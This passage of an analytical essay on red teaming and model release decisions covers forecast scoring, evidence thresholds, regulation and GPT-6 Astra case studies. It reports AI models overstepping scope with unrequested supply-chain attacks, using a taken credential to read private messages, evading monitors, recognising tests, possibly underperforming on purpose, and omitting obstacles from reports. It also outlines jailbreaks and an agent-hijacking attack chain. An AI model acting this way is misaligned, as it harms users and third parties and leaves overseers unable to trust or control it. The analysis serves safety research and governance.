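Developers could reduce these problems by asking red teams for dated forecasts and scoring them against incident logs. Before each release, the team would receive a fixed list of perhaps 20 combinations of misuse and access route, such as malware development through stolen keys or romance fraud through a reseller. For each one, it would estimate the probability that investigators will confirm at least a certain number of cases within six months. The list has to include kinds of misuse the team didn't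 find in its tests, because otherwise the study could count false alarms but not the dangers the team missed.

An outside body would hold the forecasts until the six months were over. The investigators who classify incidents shouldn't see them, because someone who knows the red team predicted a certain kind of fraud may look harder for it. The investigators would also need written definitions of each category from the start, because otherwise a developer could decide afterwards that an embarrassing case belonged in another one.

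The team would forecast attempts as well as successes, because a developer's filters can still record people trying a jailbreak after it has been fixed. If many people try it and fail, the red team was right about what attackers wanted and the repair worked. If nobody tries it, the weakness was probably less attractive than the team thought, or attackers had already heard that it no longer worked.

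The study would also need to estimate how much misuse the investigators miss. Testers could open mock criminal accounts without telling the investigators and count how many are caught. If investigators caught 20 of 50 mock accounts and confirmed 12 real cases, the true number of real cases would be around 30. This assumes that mock criminals are as easy to catch as real ones, so testers should simulate access through stolen keys and resellers as well as ordinary accounts.

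Researchers could score each forecast by squaring the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.04, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Lower scores are better. Researchers should then compare the team's average score with those of two simple alternatives, one that predicts the same misuse as with the last model and one that uses only attack success rates. OpenAI's study of ordinary failures found that a forecast of no change was hard to beat, and the same may be true of deliberate misuse.

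One developer would take years to produce enough forecasts. Five developers, each with two releases a year and 20 forecasts per release, would produce 200 a year, though not all would be independent because the same criminal groups appear in several companies' logs. Pooling the logs would also let researchers measure how often operators switch between companies' models, if the companies could match operators without exposing other customers' data. Anthropic and OpenAI already share some findings with other companies, and OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

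No score of this kind could directly validate a forecast of catastrophe. Red teams could instead forecast earlier steps that leave records, such as repeated requests for restricted biological information from people who have hidden their identity. Researchers would then learn whether the team understands who is attempting misuse and how, but they would still need other evidence to estimate the chance that such an attempt ends in mass casualties.

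## How results should inform a decision to deploy

A developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait years for red teams to build up a record of scored forecasts, so it has to act on tests whose predictive validity nobody has established. It might mistakenly release an unsafe model that could hurt people, or hold back a safe one, which would deprive customers of something useful and lose the company money. How much evidence the developer needs depends on how much worse the first mistake would be than the second.

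### How much evidence a release needs

Kaur derives a rule from how bad an unsafe release would be compared with a needless delay. If the release would be L times as bad, the developer should release the model only when the odds that it is unsafe, after the tests, are no higher than 1/L. If L is 100, the odds can't be higher than 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%.

The odds after the tests are the odds before them, O, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the results, so the results justify a release only if that ratio is no higher than:

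1 / (L × O)

With even odds beforehand and L at 100, this threshold is 0.01. Kaur calculates how many independent prompts a model would have to pass without a single failure to reach it, assuming that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one:

| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Prompts needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

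The test sets that Kaur reviewed are large enough to meet this standard only for common failures. In Kaur's example, a skilled red team's campaigns break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. That team could meet the standard with three independent campaigns that all fail to break the model.

The number of prompts needed also depends on how likely the developer thought the model was to be unsafe before testing. If it thought the chance was 10%, it would need 478 prompts in the first row instead of 915. If it thought the chance was below about 1%, it could release the model without testing it. A company that wants to launch has a reason to underestimate this chance, so it should have to justify its estimate, for instance with the record of its earlier models.

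Kaur's figures also have a practical problem. In the first row, the acceptable model fails on 1 request in 200, so it has only about a 1% chance (0.995^915) of passing all 915 prompts. A developer that insisted on a perfect result would reject nearly every acceptable model. It should instead run a longer test and count the failures. Over 3,000 prompts, the unsafe model would fail about 30 times and the acceptable one about 15. If the testers see 15 failures, the likelihood ratio is 2^15 × (0.99/0.995)^2985, or just under 0.01, which meets the same standard.

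### Why a clean test isn't enough

Even a very large test may be unable to detect the flaw. Suppose an unsafe model has at least a 5% chance of passing, however many prompts the testers use, because it recognises the test or because they try the wrong kind of attack. If the developer initially thought the model was equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, and acceptable models always pass, a model that passes still has at least a 4.8% chance of being unsafe. That is nearly five times the limit in Kaur's example. To get below the limit, the developer needs other evidence that the test works, such as a positive control. Finding no failures therefore can't justify a release by itself when a mistake would do this much harm.

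A severe finding can by itself justify holding a model back. Suppose a team gets the public version of a model to give a beginner working help with a mass-casualty attack, and a second team reproduces the result. The developer doesn't need to know whether the prompts were typical. If the procedure would falsely produce such a finding 1% of the time, then by Kaur's reasoning the finding multiplies the odds that the model can give this help by 100. If the behaviour is rare, a test that doesn't find it would leave those odds almost unchanged.

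OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, when it added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning came six days after the company published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### If every model can be broken

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. If one successful jailbreak were enough to stop a release, none of those systems could be released. But over several generations of models, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. A developer who recorded only whether each model was jailbroken would miss this improvement.

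Kaur's rule depends on how much harm a release would do, so it can allow deploying a model that can be jailbroken. A jailbreak that produces insults and one that produces a working weapon design each count as one successful attack, but only the second could make an unsafe release 100 times worse than a delay.

The harm also depends on uplift, which is how much the model adds to the help attackers can already get. If a search engine or an open-weight model would help them equally well, the developer prevents little by holding its own model back. This argument is reasonable for one release but risky when every developer uses it, because each new model becomes part of what is already available. If ten releases in a row each gave attackers 10% more help than the one before, the last would give them 2.6 times as much as they had at the start. Developers can avoid this by also comparing each model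 with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without any AI.

A jailbreak is also less serious if other safeguards would stop the attacker. OpenAI ran its published jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra without the filters that protect the public product, so an attack that succeeds in those tests gets past only one layer of protection. The developer still has to test the layers together. In 2025, experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the experts at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and it could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and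 impersonate the user on other websites.

Given this objection, developers shouldn't have to withhold every model that someone has broken, but they should still have to show that the particular break would do little harm.

### Matching the response to the finding

Repair is the best response when the developer understands the flaw and can check the fix. The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent fit this description because engineers can change the faulty software. Fixing a jailbreak calls for a broader retest that includes new attacks. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks on each new model to make sure they still fail. In its fixed set of attacks on Astra, half the prompts came from an attacking program that the company had not used in training. It also reports results by the number of attempts an attacker gets, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

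When red teaming finds a skill that could cause harm but also has legitimate uses, such as discovering software flaws, which defenders need to do too, the developer can restrict who gets access to it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the analyst firm Futurum, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their most capable cyber configurations for approved users. This restriction is only as effective as the checks on those users, and criminals have already used stolen keys to get into other people's accounts.

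Monitoring suits misuse that becomes visible only over many messages, such as the dating scam in which each reply looked harmless, and harms that the company can interrupt before they become serious. It is a poor response when red teaming finds that a single reply could enable a catastrophe, because the company would discover the misuse too late.

A staged release makes sense when the developer is unsure how often a failure will occur in ordinary use. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a preview to a small group of trusted partners, and it continued testing during the preview. Such a preview can reveal ordinary faults before millions of people encounter them. It provides much weaker evidence about misuse, because the behavior of partners chosen for their trustworthiness shows almost nothing about what criminals would do.

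Withholding the model is the right response to a severe failure that the developer can't fix or contain. Developers of open-weight models will have to do this more often, because most of the other options don't work on downloaded copies. The same failure might therefore justify a restricted release of a hosted model but no release of an open-weight one.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

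A safety case has to begin with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, a developer might claim that offering its model to the public for a year would not noticeably raise the risk of a biological attack by a novice. One argument for this is that the model wouldn't help novices much, which the developer could support with uplift trials and tests of the model's abilities without safeguards. The 2025 laboratory trial is evidence of this kind, though it was too small to settle the question. Another argument is that novices couldn't get help past the model's safeguards. To support this, the developer needs red-team results on the finished product, a record of how many hours the attacks took, and the share of mock criminal accounts that its investigators caught.

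Red teaming can refute the argument that safeguards prevent misuse, but it is little help in testing the argument that the model gives attackers little uplift. If there is strong evidence that uplift is small, the developer can tolerate some jailbreaks. Otherwise, the case for deployment depends entirely on the safeguards, and the red team has to be correspondingly good. The case also needs a plan for keeping its safety claim true, such as a deadline for responding to new jailbreaks and a date for repeating the tests.

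Several weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they are independent. Two independent results with a likelihood ratio of 0.1 each give 0.01 together, which would meet the threshold in Kaur's example. But test results may not be independent. If the model behaves well in every test because it recognises tests, clean results on jailbreaks and biology together are only slightly stronger evidence than either alone. Kaur isn't confident that anyone can combine evidence this neatly in real safety cases, which mix measurements with expert judgement.

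The developer should also decide before testing what results would stop the release. By the time results arrive, it will have paid for training and may have announced a launch date, so it will be tempted to explain away bad results. Without a preset limit, it could see the model fail 3% of the time and then decide that 3% is acceptable. Kaur recommends that developers register their plans before they make release decisions, as medical researchers do with drug trials. The plan would name the harms, the failure rates the test must be able to detect, the method of choosing prompts and the criteria for the decision.

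OpenAI sets some of its thresholds in advance. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous capability can't go to customers until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company must have such safeguards during development too. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and on how well the safeguards work, then judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders. This process is much like a safety case. But "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify a break rate or a number of hours, so the group has a lot of room to decide after the tests what is good enough.

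### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply this framework to GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal, or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many such systems without human help. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen them in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened web browser. Tests by an outside company, Irregular, also showed a big advance. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easy tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra.

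OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. It delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and began a staged release on September 3. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got the model first and that other paying customers were to follow, while users on the free and cheapest plans were not included. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and approved defenders were to get access next.

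For deliberate misuse, restricting access made more sense than withholding the whole model, because the tests had established that Astra had the dangerous skill and defenders wanted that skill too. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, so the case for release depended heavily on the filters, account checks and monitoring around the model.

Later results support OpenAI's judgement of what the model could do. In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which has no planted route for attackers. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra took control of the network in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's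 hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the models' safeguards were off and the network had no human defenders. The result is a good reason to restrict the ability, but it doesn't show that a criminal with an ordinary account could use it.

Restricting access can't solve a problem that AISI found in another test. Before the release, AISI put Astra in a simulation to see whether it would attack targets outside the scope of a security test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants harmful code in software that others use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Even after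 AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack.

OpenAI had ranked the models in the opposite order in its own test. It gave them very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems, as its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests that imitated the original exercise, and Astra never did. Astra may have learned to avoid only this kind of misconduct. The two tests also gave the models different tasks and opportunities, so both results could be correct. Anyone who saw only OpenAI's result would have been far too confident in Astra.

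Nobody in AISI's simulation asked for an attack, so the 29.2% doesn't measure misuse. It still matters for the release, because a well-meaning customer could set off such an attack by giving an agent an ordinary task. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block this behaviour, and it cautions that the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI relies mainly on training Astra to behave as intended, and backs this up by monitoring every task in which the public version uses tools. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try.

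OpenAI also released Astra knowing that it sometimes misbehaved. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the company recorded 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. In one case, Astra took a credential and used it to read private messages. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks. If customers ran a million similar tasks a day, that rate would produce more than 600 flags a day, though some could be false alarms. Halving the rate is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the remaining rate is acceptable. To show that, OpenAI would have to report how much harm these failures do and how many the monitors catch in time.

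### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

On September 28, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind the problem. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but the model also sometimes carried on without asking for permission.

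OpenAI's decision is valuable evidence that a developer will sometimes act on a bad result, even at a commercial cost, because none of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed had stopped a release. But the failures concerned the model's own behavior, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI would withhold a model because of a finding about misuse.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's account of its tests, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising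 tests and was better at evading monitors in some tests.

The omitted obstacles resemble one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. They may have been much less serious, and GPT-6.2 may have met the same standard. But Jain described that standard only in general terms, so outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI lowered it. A threshold published before the tests would have settled the question.

OpenAI responded to the findings about misuse by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses, because the model had become easier to jailbreak than before. It planned to offer a version with fewer cyber refusals only to a smaller group of separately approved users. Because safety can regress between versions, a safety case for one version doesn't automatically cover the next, even when the two share a name.

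OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.2 had improved little on GPT-6 Astra in biology, but outside tests by Sequitur Research found large improvements, and those by SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Zvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. Another possibility is that the tests measured different skills. A cautious developer should plan for the higher estimate until it knows which explanation is right.

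### When a competitor won't wait

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic changed that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a serious argument for this. If a rival will soon offer an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, attackers can switch to it, and a company that pauses alone prevents little harm. In Kaur's terms, competition lowers L, because some of the harm would happen anyway. But every company that isn't clearly ahead can use the same argument, and if they all do, a bad test result won't stop any of them from deploying. A company can also easily persuade itself that its rivals are close behind. The new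 condition makes the response to a finding depend on a judgement about other companies, which red teaming can't test.

### Who judges the results

A developer that judges its own model has a conflict of interest in nearly every part of the decision. It estimates the starting odds that the model is unsafe, chooses the tests, classifies the failures and decides how bad an unsafe release would be. It also bears most of the losses from a delay, while much of the harm from misuse falls on other people. Suppose an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay for society, but only ten times as bad for the developer. The developer would then accept up to a 9% chance that the model is unsafe, while society would want a limit of 1%.

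These companies are under considerable financial pressure. Bloomberg notes that GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls for OpenAI to remove that power. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also wants the company to make its thresholds measurable, let outsiders enforce them, and notify the authorities when a model crosses one.

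The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce that risk. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Act doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, so developers who do the required testing still have to decide for themselves what result is good enough.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act focuses on disclosure. According to TensorFeed, a website for AI developers, a covered company must publish a report before it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risk and describe the role of any outside evaluator, though the company can comply without hiring one. TensorFeed puts the revenue threshold for coverage at $500 million.

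These duties also don't cover most of the misuse that companies have recorded. OpenAI wrote a separate governance framework to meet them. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines systemic risk as a model foreseeably causing more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage in one incident. A romance scam would fall far short of this definition, however many people it cheated. Developers therefore have much more freedom in responding to findings about fraud than about weapons.

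OpenAI has backed mandatory national safety requirements and two California bills: SB 813, on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. Standards are necessary because an independent test can still be flawed, as AISI's setup error showed. Kaur proposes that independent evaluators check whether a test had enough trials, covered the right attacks and was likely to generalise to new ones, so that a developer couldn't pass an audit by accurately reporting an inadequate test.
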